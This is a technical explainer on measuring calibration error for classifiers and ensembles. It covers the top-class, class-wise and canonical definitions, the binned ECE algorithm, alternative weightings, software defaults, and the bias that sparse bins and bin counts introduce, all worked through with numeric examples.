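# Binned and class-aggregated calibration error for classifier ensembles: definitions, weighting and the effect of sparse bins

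## What does it mean for an ensemble's probabilities to be calibrated?

A classifier is calibrated when the probabilities it outputs match the frequencies with which the classes occur. If a calibrated classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 inputs, about 80 of those choices should be right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where rain should follow about eight in ten forecasts of an 80% chance of rain, and a single dry day doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Calibration error measures the mismatch between probabilities and frequencies. Researchers usually estimate it by sorting predictions into bins (intervals of probability values) and comparing the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency. The result depends on the choice of bins and the amount of data. For an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several trained models into one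 probability vector, it also depends on the number of models.

Calibrated probabilities make decisions simpler. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) work through a case where a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best policy is to act only when the probability is above 0.8, a threshold that follows directly from that ratio. With a poorly calibrated classifier, users have to search for the best threshold, and search again whenever the ratio changes.

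### Averaged probabilities and counted votes

A K-class classifier takes an input x and outputs a probability vector p(x), which has one number between 0 and 1 for each class, with the K numbers summing to 1. The entry pₖ(x) is the classifier's confidence in class k, and the class with the largest entry is its top prediction. For instance, given the measurements of an iris flower, a classifier might output (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the species setosa, versicolor and virginica, which makes setosa the top prediction. Many papers use "confidence" only for the largest entry, but the wider sense is necessary when assessing the other classes' probabilities too.

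Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, starts from random weights and takes the training examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) explains that the predictions of such models can differ markedly on individual inputs. An ensemble consists of several of these models, and there are two common ways to combine the outputs of its M members into one vector.

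Probability averaging takes the mean of the members' vectors:

pₖ(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(x), where pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(x) is member m's confidence in class k.

Vote counting keeps only each member's top prediction. The vote share of class k is the fraction of members whose top prediction is k, and it serves as the ensemble's confidence in k:

vₖ(x) = (number of members with top prediction k) / M.

The average probabilities and the vote shares can favor different classes. Suppose three of five members output (0.6, 0.4, 0.0) and the other two output (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The average is (0.40, 0.56, 0.04), which is highest for class 2, while the vote shares are (0.6, 0.4, 0.0), which are highest for class 1.

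Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, note that ensembles usually average their members' probabilities, but build their own theory on vote shares. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that vote shares are also an average, taken after replacing each member's probabilities with a one-hot vector that has a 1 for the top prediction and 0 everywhere else. Any definition of calibration for a probability vector therefore applies to both kinds of ensemble, although the same members may form a well-calibrated ensemble under one rule and a poorly calibrated one under the other.

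### Top-class, class-wise and canonical calibration

With more than two classes, "the probabilities match the frequencies" can mean several things. Write X for a random input, Y for its true class and Ŷ for the top prediction. Top-class calibration concerns only the largest entry:

P(Y = Ŷ | max p(X) = q) = q, for every q.

In the earlier iris vector (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the largest probability is 0.7. Among all flowers whose largest predicted probability is 0.7, whichever species it is for, 70% should belong to the predicted species. The other two probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, don't affect this condition.

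Class-wise calibration makes a demand on every entry, one class at a time:

P(Y = k | pₖ(X) = q) = q, for every class k and every q.

Of all flowers given a probability of 0.2 for virginica, whatever their other two probabilities, 20% should be virginica. Likewise, 70% of those given 0.7 for setosa should be setosa, and 10% of those given 0.1 for versicolor should be versicolor.

Canonical calibration concerns the full vector:

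P(Y = k | p(X) = s) = sₖ, for every class k and every vector s.

Among the flowers that receive exactly (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), 70% should be setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica.

The names vary between papers. Top-class calibration is often called "confidence calibration", and canonical calibration is often called "joint", "full", "strong" or "multiclass" calibration. "Top-label calibration" is ambiguous. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses it as a synonym for confidence calibration, but in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) it is a stricter condition that also fixes the predicted class, so the setosa predictions at 0.7 must be right 70% of the time on their own.

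Canonical calibration is the strongest of the three definitions and implies the other two. Each group of inputs they use is a union of groups that share a full probability vector, and if the frequencies match the predictions in every smaller group, they also match in the union. The converse does not hold. For example, if every flower receives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and the true shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the classifier is top-class calibrated, but its probabilities for versicolor and virginica are both wrong.

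Jiang and colleagues call top-class calibration weaker than class-wise calibration, and Silva Filho and colleagues likewise present the three notions as increasingly strong. That is a fair rule of thumb, since class-wise calibration constrains every class, but it is not a theorem. A footnote in the same survey gives a counterexample with 40 inputs in four groups of ten:

| Output vector | True classes (1, 2, 3) |
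|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

The predictions in this example are class-wise calibrated. For instance, twenty inputs have 0.4 for class 1, and eight of them (3 + 5) belong to class 1. But the largest entry is 0.4 only in the top two rows, where the top prediction is right for 7 of 20 inputs (4 + 3), or 35% rather than 40%. Class-wise calibration pools the second row with the third, where 0.4 is not the largest entry, and the surplus in one offsets the shortfall in the other. So canonical calibration implies both of the others, and neither of those implies the other.

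Researchers relaxed canonical calibration, the strongest notion, into weaker ones because of the number of samples it requires, according to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024). If every probability had to be a multiple of 0.1, a three-class vector could take 66 values and a ten-class vector 92,378, which is about nine times the number of images in a test set of 10,000. The largest probability alone could take at most ten values.

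Top-class calibration gives no guarantee about the probabilities of the other classes, which matters most when an unlikely outcome is the dangerous one. For example, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that a physician may care a good deal about the second or third most likely disease.

### Why a calibrated classifier can be useless

Suppose that 90% of a clinic's patients have condition A, 7% have B and 3% have C, and that a classifier outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for every patient. It is calibrated in all three senses because the conditions occur in those proportions among the patients who receive that output. Its most probable class is correct for 90% of patients, but it cannot distinguish one patient from another. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always outputs 0.1 for each class is also perfectly calibrated, but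 its accuracy is only 10%.

A classifier can also be accurate without being calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image networks, an old 5-layer LeNet design and a 110-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence in its top prediction closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

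Proper scoring rules take account of both qualities. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if no other report gives an equally low expected loss. The Brier score and the log-loss are both strictly proper. The Brier score sums, over the classes, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. The log-loss (cross-entropy) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred.

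The expected value of any proper score splits into two parts. The calibration part is the average distance between the classifier's output vector and the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive that vector, where the score determines how distance is measured. The other part is the loss that would remain if those true frequencies replaced the outputs, and it reflects how well the classifier separates the classes.

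Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate the split with ten inputs. Four receive (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), and their true classes occur in the proportions 3 : 1 : 0. Six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with proportions 1 : 3 : 2. The mean Brier score is 0.712, of which 0.195 is the calibration part and 0.517 the remainder. The clinic's classifier has a Brier score of 0.184 and a calibration part of zero. The Brier score alone therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is well calibrated. A model's score can improve while its calibration gets worse, if the remainder falls by more than the calibration part rises.

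### Reliability diagrams, and why they need bins

Finding the calibration part requires the true frequency behind each output. This was easy in the ten-input example because only two vectors occurred. A network's outputs vary continuously. It may give the top prediction a probability of 0.8314027 for only one image in the test set, and the observed frequency at that value is then either 0 or 1, whatever the true frequency is. Guo and colleagues point out that no finite sample is enough to compute the probability in the definition of top-class calibration. Vote shares are a partial exception. With ten members, they can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so values repeat.

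The standard remedy is to group similar confidences into bins and treat each bin as one value. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten such bins. Rain followed 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, so those forecasts were about right. It followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those were too low.

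A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the average confidence in each bin on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal. For the top prediction, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. Expected calibration error, the most common summary of the diagram, is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

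Some older diagrams plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the average confidence, which can hide an error. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a two-class classifier that assigns the positive class a probability of 0 on four inputs, one of which is positive, and a probability of 1 on another four, three of which are positive. With two bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, the same as the observed frequencies, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated even though its probabilities differ from those frequencies by 0.25 in both bins.

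Wide bins group confidences that may need different corrections, while narrow bins contain too few examples to estimate a frequency reliably. No width suits every dataset, and the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) leave the number of bins to manual tuning.

### Why middle confidences are rare

A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so Guo and colleagues place a histogram of confidences above theirs. Such histograms are usually lopsided for trained networks. Nixon and colleagues report that top-class confidences cluster near 1, so typically only one or two of the 10 to 20 bins in common use contribute most of the expected calibration error. They also report that the vast majority of probabilities across all classes are tiny.

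The entries of a probability vector sum to 1, so with 100 classes, at most one entry can exceed 0.5 and at least 90 must be below 0.1.

Accuracy also explains part of the crowding at the extremes. If a classifier is top-class calibrated and 95% accurate, its average top confidence must also be 95%. At most one input in six can then have a top confidence of 0.7 or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 95%. A good classifier on an easy task should therefore show crowding at the extremes, so crowding by itself is not a sign of miscalibration.

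Training with cross-entropy pushes further in the same direction, and this does cause miscalibration. A network classifies a training example correctly once the true class has the largest probability, but the cross-entropy reaches zero only when that probability equals 1, so training can keep lowering the loss after every label is right. The easiest way is to enlarge the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Tripling them to (6, 3, 0) gives about (0.950, 0.047, 0.002), with the ranking unchanged. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) derives this effect for examples that the network already classifies correctly, and shows that the size of the logits grows during training.

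Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined how this affects predictions on unseen data. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The predicted probabilities for test images became steadily more concentrated on a single class, for wrong predictions as well as right ones. After the 150th pass through the training data, the average test log-loss began to rise, entirely because of the misclassified images.

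These measurements come from image networks from 2020 or earlier. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that later architectures have only partly corrected the overconfidence. The arguments from arithmetic and accuracy do not depend on the architecture, and the argument from accuracy gets stronger as classifiers improve.

An ensemble produces some intermediate confidences, but only where its members disagree. When all of them choose the same class, that class has a vote share of exactly 1 and the others have 0. Even with ensembles of 100 networks, Jiang and colleagues worried about having too few samples at confidences around 0.5, so they pooled the classes into shared bins.

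## How is expected calibration error computed?

The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) refers both to a property of the classifier over the whole population of inputs it might receive and to an approximation of that property, which researchers compute from a test set using bins.

### The population value and the binned estimate

Write P̂ for the classifier's confidence in its top prediction Ŷ. The population quantity is

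E[ |P(Y = Ŷ | P̂) − P̂| ],

the average absolute difference between the confidence and the true frequency of correct predictions at that confidence. Suppose a classifier has a top confidence of 0.9 on half of all inputs and is right on 84% of them, and a top confidence of 0.6 on the other half and is right on 62%. The population value is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04.

Sources differ on whether "expected calibration error" (ECE) means the population value or its binned estimate. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the population value the "true calibration error" and uses "ECE" for the binned estimate. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the population value "ECE" and the binned estimate "binned ECE".

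Binning can change the calibration error even with unlimited data. Suppose a classifier is right 92% of the time at a confidence of 0.82 and 78% of the time at 0.88, and the two confidences are equally common. The population value is 0.10, but a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.85, so the binned value is zero. The textbook proves that, for a known population, binning cannot raise the value, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel before the absolute value is taken. It also gives a two-bin example where the population value is 1/2 and the binned value is ε/4, for small ε. A finite test set adds sampling error, which tends to push the estimate up, so a reported ECE may be above or below the population value.

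The difficulty remains without bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can consistently estimate the squared version of the population value from finite samples. Accuracy could change abruptly between nearby confidences, so examples with similar confidences may not help to estimate the accuracy at a particular confidence.

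### The algorithm

The usual estimate takes five steps:

1. For each of the n test inputs, record the largest probability as the confidence, and whether the top prediction is correct.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into M bins and assign each input to the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each non-empty bin m, compute the accuracy acc(m), which is the fraction of correct predictions, and the mean confidence conf(m).
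4. Multiply the absolute gap between the two by the bin's share of the inputs, nₘ/n.
5. Add the results.

As a formula,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

Take 1,000 images whose confidences fall into three bins:

| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| 150 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
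| 800 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.0320 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.043. The confidences imply 27.5, 127.5 and 776 correct predictions in the three bins, but the classifier made 24, 120 and 744. The shortfalls of 3.5, 7.5 and 32 add up to 43 per thousand predictions, which matches the ECE.

All three bins are overconfident, so the ECE of 0.043 is also the difference between the average confidence over all images (0.931) and the overall accuracy (0.888). Moving the bin boundaries doesn't change the ECE as long as every new bin is also overconfident. The boundaries matter when the classifier is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

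### From a two-class measure to the standard version

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) to compare methods that correct a classifier's probabilities after training. They repeated the definition in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later papers usually cite as the source of ECE. In one test on simulated data in the 2015 paper, their correction method reduced a support vector machine's ECE from 0.28 to 0.03.

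Their classifiers had two classes, positive and negative. They sorted the test cases by the probability of the positive class, divided them into ten bins, and compared the fraction of positives in each bin with the mean probability. As Nixon and colleagues point out, this description doesn't specify how to form the bins or how to handle more than two classes. The 2015 paper describes a correction method that sorts predictions into "subsets of equal size", but its passage on ECE specifies only a fixed number of bins, which could reasonably mean bins of equal length or bins with equal numbers of predictions.

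In 2017, Guo and colleagues divided the interval from 0 to 1 into bins of equal length, used only the confidence in the top prediction, and replaced the fraction of positives with accuracy. In most papers, "ECE" now refers to this version, although *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* lists some that call it "top-label ECE".

The two versions can disagree even with two classes. Suppose a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.2 on half the inputs, of which 10% are positive, and 0.8 on the other half, of which 70% are positive. Both probabilities are 0.1 too high, so the 2015 version gives 0.10. The top prediction always has a confidence of 0.8. It is right 90% of the time when it is negative and 70% of the time when it is positive, which averages to 80%, so the 2017 version gives zero.

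### What each weighting rewards

Weighting by bin size makes every image count equally. Other summaries of the same gaps weight them differently:

- The unweighted mean gap treats all non-empty bins alike. In the example it is (0.07 + 0.05 + 0.04)/3 = 0.053.
- Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.07. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced it together with ECE.
- Root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE) squares the gaps, averages them by bin size and takes the square root: √(0.05 × 0.07² + 0.15 × 0.05² + 0.80 × 0.04²) = 0.044.

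Valdenegro-Toro also defines a plain "calibration error", the unweighted sum of the gaps. It equals 0.16 here and tends to grow with the number of bins.

Suppose a developer has time either to eliminate the gap in the smallest bin or to reduce the gap in the largest bin from 0.04 to 0.03, but not both.

| Measure | Original | Smallest bin corrected | Largest bin improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0430 | 0.0395 | 0.0350 |
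| Unweighted mean gap | 0.0533 | 0.0300 | 0.0500 |
| MCE | 0.0700 | 0.0500 | 0.0700 |
| RMSCE | 0.0436 | 0.0407 | 0.0366 |

ECE and RMSCE are lower after the small improvement to 800 images, while the unweighted mean and MCE are lower after the complete correction of 50. ECE suits a user who cares about the average prediction, but it suits a hospital less well if the 50 uncertain cases are the ones where doctors rely on the probability.

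Guo and colleagues recommend MCE for high-risk applications for this reason. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness in clinical risk models, computed both measures for 1,248 group-level results. The average MCE was 0.341, about five times the average ECE, and the study concludes that an audit based on ECE alone understates the worst miscalibration. But some of that difference may be noise. A bin with a single image and a confidence of 0.55 has a gap of 0.45 if the prediction is right and 0.55 if it is wrong, however well calibrated the classifier is. That bin would get almost no weight in the ECE but could determine the MCE.

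With the same bins, ECE never exceeds RMSCE, and RMSCE never exceeds MCE. All three are equal when every bin has the same gap. The example's ECE and RMSCE are close because its gaps are similar. Because RMSCE squares the gaps, it is larger for the same ECE when the error is concentrated in a few predictions. If 90% of the images were in bins with no gap and 10% were in bins with a gap of 0.43, the ECE would still be 0.043 but the RMSCE would be 0.136.

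Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps, partly because measures that used them produced more similar model rankings. They trained ten models on each of three image datasets and calculated the average rank correlation between measures, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 for squared gaps and 0.43 for absolute gaps, and on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) it was 0.27 and 0.20. But on MNIST (handwritten digits) it was lower for squared gaps, at 0.19, than for absolute gaps, at 0.35. These results only weakly support a general preference for squared gaps, and measures that produce similar rankings can still be wrong.

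### Choices that a reported ECE may leave out

Equal-width bins all have the same length, such as 0.1. Equal-mass bins, also called "adaptive", "quantile" or "equal-frequency" bins, come from sorting the predictions by confidence and cutting the list into M equal parts. Every bin then has the same weight, so ECE equals the unweighted mean gap. *h-calibration* (2025) describes equal-width bins with absolute gaps as the most common configuration in the literature. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 equal-mass bins to avoid the empty high-confidence bins that equal widths produce when one class is much more common than the other.

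Equal-mass bins are narrow where predictions are common and wide where they are rare. With ten of them, the lowest bin in the example would hold the 50 least confident images and 50 from the middle group. If the gap is 0.05 throughout the middle group and also uniform within the top group, the lowest bin's gap would be 0.06, and the MCE would fall from 0.07 to 0.06. The ECE would remain 0.043.

On real data, equal-width and equal-mass bins usually give similar results. In *KAISEN*, the average ECE with ten bins was 0.069 for equal widths and 0.076 for equal masses, and the two rankings of the results were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.96). The largest difference for a single result was 0.069, as large as the average equal-width ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) made the same comparison for language models that rate their own confidence in answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test.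 When the models used a scale from 0 to 100, the two versions of ECE differed by up to 0.037, because the ratings clustered on a few values. On a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01. Clusters are a particular problem for equal-mass bins because a boundary may fall within a group of identical confidences, and the order of the file then determines which bin each prediction goes into.

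The number of bins is sometimes fixed by convention and sometimes computed from the number of predictions, n. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the Sturges rule, log₂ n + 1, rounded up, with a minimum of five bins. Valdenegro-Toro mentions the square root of n as a heuristic, and scikit-learn's *sklearn.calibration.calibration_curve*, a function for drawing reliability diagrams, offers the cube root. These rules give 11, 32 and 10 bins for 1,000 predictions, and 15, 100 and 22 for 10,000.

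The rule for assigning values that fall on a bin edge seldom matters for a network's continuous outputs, but it can matter for vote shares. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge of each bin and exclude the lower one, so a confidence of 0.8 goes in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. *MedML*, which predicts the severity of COVID-19 in children, includes the lower edge instead, so 0.8 goes in the next bin up. With ten ensemble members and ten equal-width bins, every vote share lies exactly on an edge. Guo's rule gives each share from 0.1 to 1 its own bin, while *MedML*'s puts 0.9 and 1 together in the last bin, where overconfidence at one can offset underconfidence at the other. Votes can also tie for the top class. The confidence is the same whichever class is chosen, but the accuracy may differ, so the calibration error can depend on the tie-breaking rule. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) is unusually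 complete in specifying which edge each bin includes, how ties are broken and how empty bins are treated.

Using the midpoint of a bin instead of its mean confidence can have a much larger effect. If the three groups in the example occupy the bins 0.5–0.6, 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1, the midpoints are 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95. The gap for the 800 most confident images falls from 0.04 to 0.02, and the ECE falls from 0.043 to 0.027 with no change in the classifier. Midpoints can also produce a gap where none exists. If those 800 images had an accuracy of 0.97, equal to their mean confidence, the midpoint would still give a gap of 0.02. *MedML* uses both conventions, comparing its calibration plot with bin centers but computing ECE from mean predictions.

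### Defaults in software

A paper that reports only "ECE" may have inherited these choices from a library, and the libraries differ:

| Library | Default number of bins | Default type of bin |
|---|---|---|
| TorchMetrics | 15 | equal-width |
| TorchUncertainty | 10 | equal-width |
| MAPIE | 50 | not specified in the documentation |
| TensorFlow Probability | none; the user must choose | equal-width |

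TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error* and TorchUncertainty's *CalibrationError* both use absolute gaps by default and offer MCE and RMSCE as options. MAPIE cites the 2015 paper for its measure but uses five times as many bins as that paper. TensorFlow Probability implements Guo and colleagues' formula and has a separate function, *tfp.stats.expected_calibration_error_quantiles*, for equal-mass bins.

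Functions don't always compute what their labels suggest. TorchMetrics describes its two-class version as "top-label" calibration error, but its worked example uses the probability of the positive class. That example has five predictions and two bins, and its documented MCE is 0.3167, while top-class confidences would give 0.29. *Expected calibration error (ECE)*, devmotion's documentation for a Julia package, defines ECE on full probability vectors and averages over the non-empty bins without weighting them by size.

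Users of scikit-learn's reliability-diagram function can compute the same unweighted average by accident. The function uses five equal-width bins by default and returns the observed frequency and mean probability for each non-empty bin, but not the number of predictions. Averaging the gaps in the example gives 0.053, whereas the ECE is 0.043. To compute the ECE, users need to count the predictions in each bin separately.

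## How do sparse bins, bin count and sample size distort the result?

Sampling noise tends to raise a binned estimate of calibration error, while cancellation between overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin lowers it. Narrower bins reduce cancellation but are noisier because they hold fewer predictions. A larger test set reduces the noise but not the cancellation.

### Why a perfectly calibrated classifier has a non-zero ECE

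Take a bin of n predictions from a calibrated classifier, all with confidence p. Each prediction is right with probability p, so the observed accuracy has mean p and standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). The accuracy is above p in some test sets and below it in others, and these deviations average to zero. Their absolute values do not. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

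E|acc − p| ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 50 predictions at a confidence of 0.55, their observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.070, and the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.056.

Now divide a test set of N predictions into B equal-mass bins. Each bin holds N/B predictions and has a weight of 1/B, so the expected ECE is

noise floor ≈ √(2B/(πN)) × the mean of √(p(1 − p)) over the bins.

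The noise floor is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on test sets of this size. If all confidences are close to 0.9, it takes these values:

| Bins | 1,000 predictions | 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.024 |

Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the floor, and quadrupling the number of predictions halves it. With 15 bins, it takes about 34,000 predictions to bring the floor down to 0.005. The normal approximation is slightly off when bins hold very few predictions. For 1,000 predictions in 100 bins of ten each, it gives a floor of 0.076, while the exact binomial value is 0.070.

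The floor also depends on how the confidences are spread. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 1, the mean is still 0.9, but the mean of √(p(1 − p)) falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the floor falls by a third. Using the classifier's overall accuracy as p therefore gives an upper limit for the floor.

The ECE varies around this average from one test set to another. For a calibrated classifier and equal-mass bins, its standard deviation is about 0.6 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which does not depend on the number of bins. With 1,000 predictions at 0.9, this is about 0.006. Most test sets would then give an ECE between 0.018 and 0.041 with 15 bins, so a result of 0.05 would be evidence of miscalibration but 0.03 would not. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber prove a related result for squared gaps, that the binned estimate stays close to its expected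 value, within a margin that does not depend on the number of bins. Using too many bins therefore biases the estimate without making it noticeably more variable across test sets.

Noise does not simply add to a real error. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, approximate the expected gap in a bin whose true gap is μ as

σ√(2/π) · exp(−μ²/(2σ²)) + μ · [1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)],

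where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is zero, only the noise term √(2/π)·σ remains. If μ is several times larger than σ, the result is almost exactly μ, because noise then pushes the gap up about as often as down. The next table applies the formula to 15 equal-mass bins that all have an accuracy of 0.9 and the same true gap.

| True calibration error | Average ECE, 1,000 predictions | Average ECE, 10,000 predictions |
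|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.050 |

With 1,000 predictions, a perfectly calibrated classifier and one with a true calibration error of 0.02 differ by only 0.005 in average ECE. Subtracting the floor from the reported value would overcorrect, turning the 0.053 in the last row into 0.024, less than half the true error.

### When one sparse bin matters

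A bin's noise contribution to ECE is its expected gap times its share of the predictions, which comes to √(2p(1 − p)n/π)/N. At a given confidence, this grows with the square root of the bin's count n, so a bin with 16 times as many predictions contributes four times as much noise. A bin with a single prediction can change the ECE by at most 1/N.

The 1,000 images from the earlier worked example, with an ECE of 0.043, show the effect:

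| Images | Mean confidence | Observed gap | Standard error of the gap | Expected noise contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.0028 |
| 150 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.0035 |
| 800 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.0038 |

A calibrated classifier with these confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.010, so noise cannot explain an ECE of 0.043. Most of the evidence of miscalibration comes from the fullest bin, where the gap is more than six standard errors. The sparse bin has the largest gap but provides the weakest evidence, because its gap is only one standard error. A calibrated bin of that size would have a gap at least as large in roughly four out of ten test sets.

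The MCE of 0.07 comes entirely from that sparse bin. A calibrated classifier would have an expected MCE of at least 0.056 here, so we can infer almost nothing about calibration from the observed value. The unweighted mean gap is only a little more robust. Its expected value under perfect calibration is 0.028, about half of the observed 0.053, and two-thirds of that 0.028 comes from the sparse bin.

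When calibration error is computed from squared gaps, a calibrated bin of five predictions adds as much noise on average as one of 5,000 at the same confidence. The expected squared gap in a calibrated bin of n predictions with confidence p is p(1 − p)/n. Multiplying this by the bin's share of all N predictions, n/N, gives p(1 − p)/N, which doesn't depend on n.

Chatterjee and Barber calculate the total for a calibrated classifier whose confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With B equal-width bins, the expected squared error is

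(B/(6N)) × (1 − (1 − 1/B)ᴺ),

where 1/6 is the average of p(1 − p) and the second factor is the probability that a given bin is not empty. For 15 bins and 1,000 predictions this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.05. They also prove that, for any classifier, the expected estimate differs from the binned population value by at most B/N.

### How errors cancel inside a bin

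For any bin A, let D(A) be the expected value of correctness minus confidence, where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and predictions outside the bin contribute zero. D(A) is positive if the classifier is underconfident in the bin on average and negative if it is overconfident. Its absolute value equals the bin's gap times the bin's share of all predictions, so the binned population value is the sum of |D(A)| over the bins.

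Split A into two smaller bins, A₁ and A₂. Then D(A) = D(A₁) + D(A₂), and by the triangle inequality

|D(A)| ≤ |D(A₁)| + |D(A₂)|.

Merging two bins can lower the population calibration error but never raise it. The error falls only when one bin is overconfident and the other underconfident, because their errors then offset each other. The same reasoning, applied to each confidence level within a bin, shows that the binned value can't exceed the unbinned value for any choice of bins.

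Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 450 with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean confidence is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.58 = 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465, which is 155 times as large.

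More bins do not always reveal the error. With 11 equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.545 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.465. With 12, both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.583, and the ECE returns to 0.003. The inequality applies only when every new bin lies inside an old one, as when 20 bins replace 10.

On a finite test set, cutting every bin in half can only raise the reported ECE or leave it unchanged. The rise may come from real errors that the wider bins concealed or from extra noise in the narrower ones. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 predictions around 0.9, going from 50 to 100 bins raises the average ECE by about 0.02, all of it noise. A higher ECE with more bins therefore does not by itself show that the wider bins concealed real errors.

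Equal-mass bins do not remove the conflict between the two errors. Each bin gets enough predictions, but the bins have to be wide where predictions are rare. Nixon and colleagues list this as a limitation of their adaptive measure and suggest that a noisier estimate that compares only similar confidences may be better in such regions.

### How many bins are best?

The amount of calibration error that binning can hide depends on how quickly accuracy can change with confidence. Suppose that a small change in confidence changes accuracy by at most L times as much (a Lipschitz condition). With B equal-width bins, each of width 1/B, the difference between accuracy and confidence can then vary by at most (1 + L)/B within a bin. Binning hides error only when positive and negative differences in the same bin offset each other. A difference that changes sign within a bin cannot exceed (1 + L)/B in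 size anywhere in that bin, so binning hides an error of at most (1 + L)/B.

Futami and Fujisawa prove this limit in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* and combine it with one for noise. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between the reported ECE and the population value is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/N).

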